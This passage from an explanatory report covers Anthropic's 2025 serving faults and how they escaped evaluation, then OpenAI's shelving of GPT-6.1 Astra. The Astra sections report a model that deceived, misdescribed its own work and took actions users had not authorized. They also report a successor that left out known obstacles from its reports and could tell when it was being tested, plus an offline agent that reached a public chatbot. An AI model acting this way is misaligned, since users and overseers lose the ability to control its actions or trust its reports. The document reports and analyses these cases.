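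1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If faults independently affected 0.8 per cent of requests, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30 per cent chance of encountering at least one. The real faults weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the bad answers could easily have looked like an effect of what the affected users had written.

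To find these faults, an evaluator would have had to send the same requests to the same model by different routes; swapping weights and prompts would not have found any of them. The faulty setting that inserted foreign characters, for instance, affected Anthropic's service but not Amazon's or Google's platforms. An outsider could have compared Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's service and one of the other platforms without access to its weights, although a rare fault takes many requests to detect.

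Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often gets the final answer right despite an isolated mistake. The company has added a check for unexpected characters and plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems people use.

The sampling fault appeared when the August rewrite removed a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024. The workaround was for a related error, but it also happened to hide a deeper fault in the method for finding the most probable tokens. Restoring the old code stopped the bad answers, but the lasting fix was to replace the approximate method with an exact one. Fixing one model also wasn't enough. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), eight days after reversing the change for Haiku 3.5.

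### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to describe accurately what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without asking them first.

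The public had not used Astra, so OpenAI had to judge the harm it might do rather than count complaints. Astra was meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, where a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage before anyone notices. If it also misreports its actions, the user may never find out. Those faults would justify withholding the model even if they were rare. Delaying the release also exposed nobody to the new model's faults, whereas each extra day the GPT-4o update stayed in use had affected users.

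A change in the weights is the likely cause, given the comparison with the predecessor, but the published accounts give no rates and don't describe tests that kept the configuration fixed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks but had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized action, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the same training produced both the persistence and the unauthorized actions, a prompt telling the model to stay within its task might not be enough, and the company would then have to change the training. Mint adds that a different model was responsible for an incident on 20 September, in which an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot.

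OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. The report also found more signs that GPT-6.2 could tell when it was being tested, so OpenAI would need to check the model's reports of real work as well as its answers to test questions.
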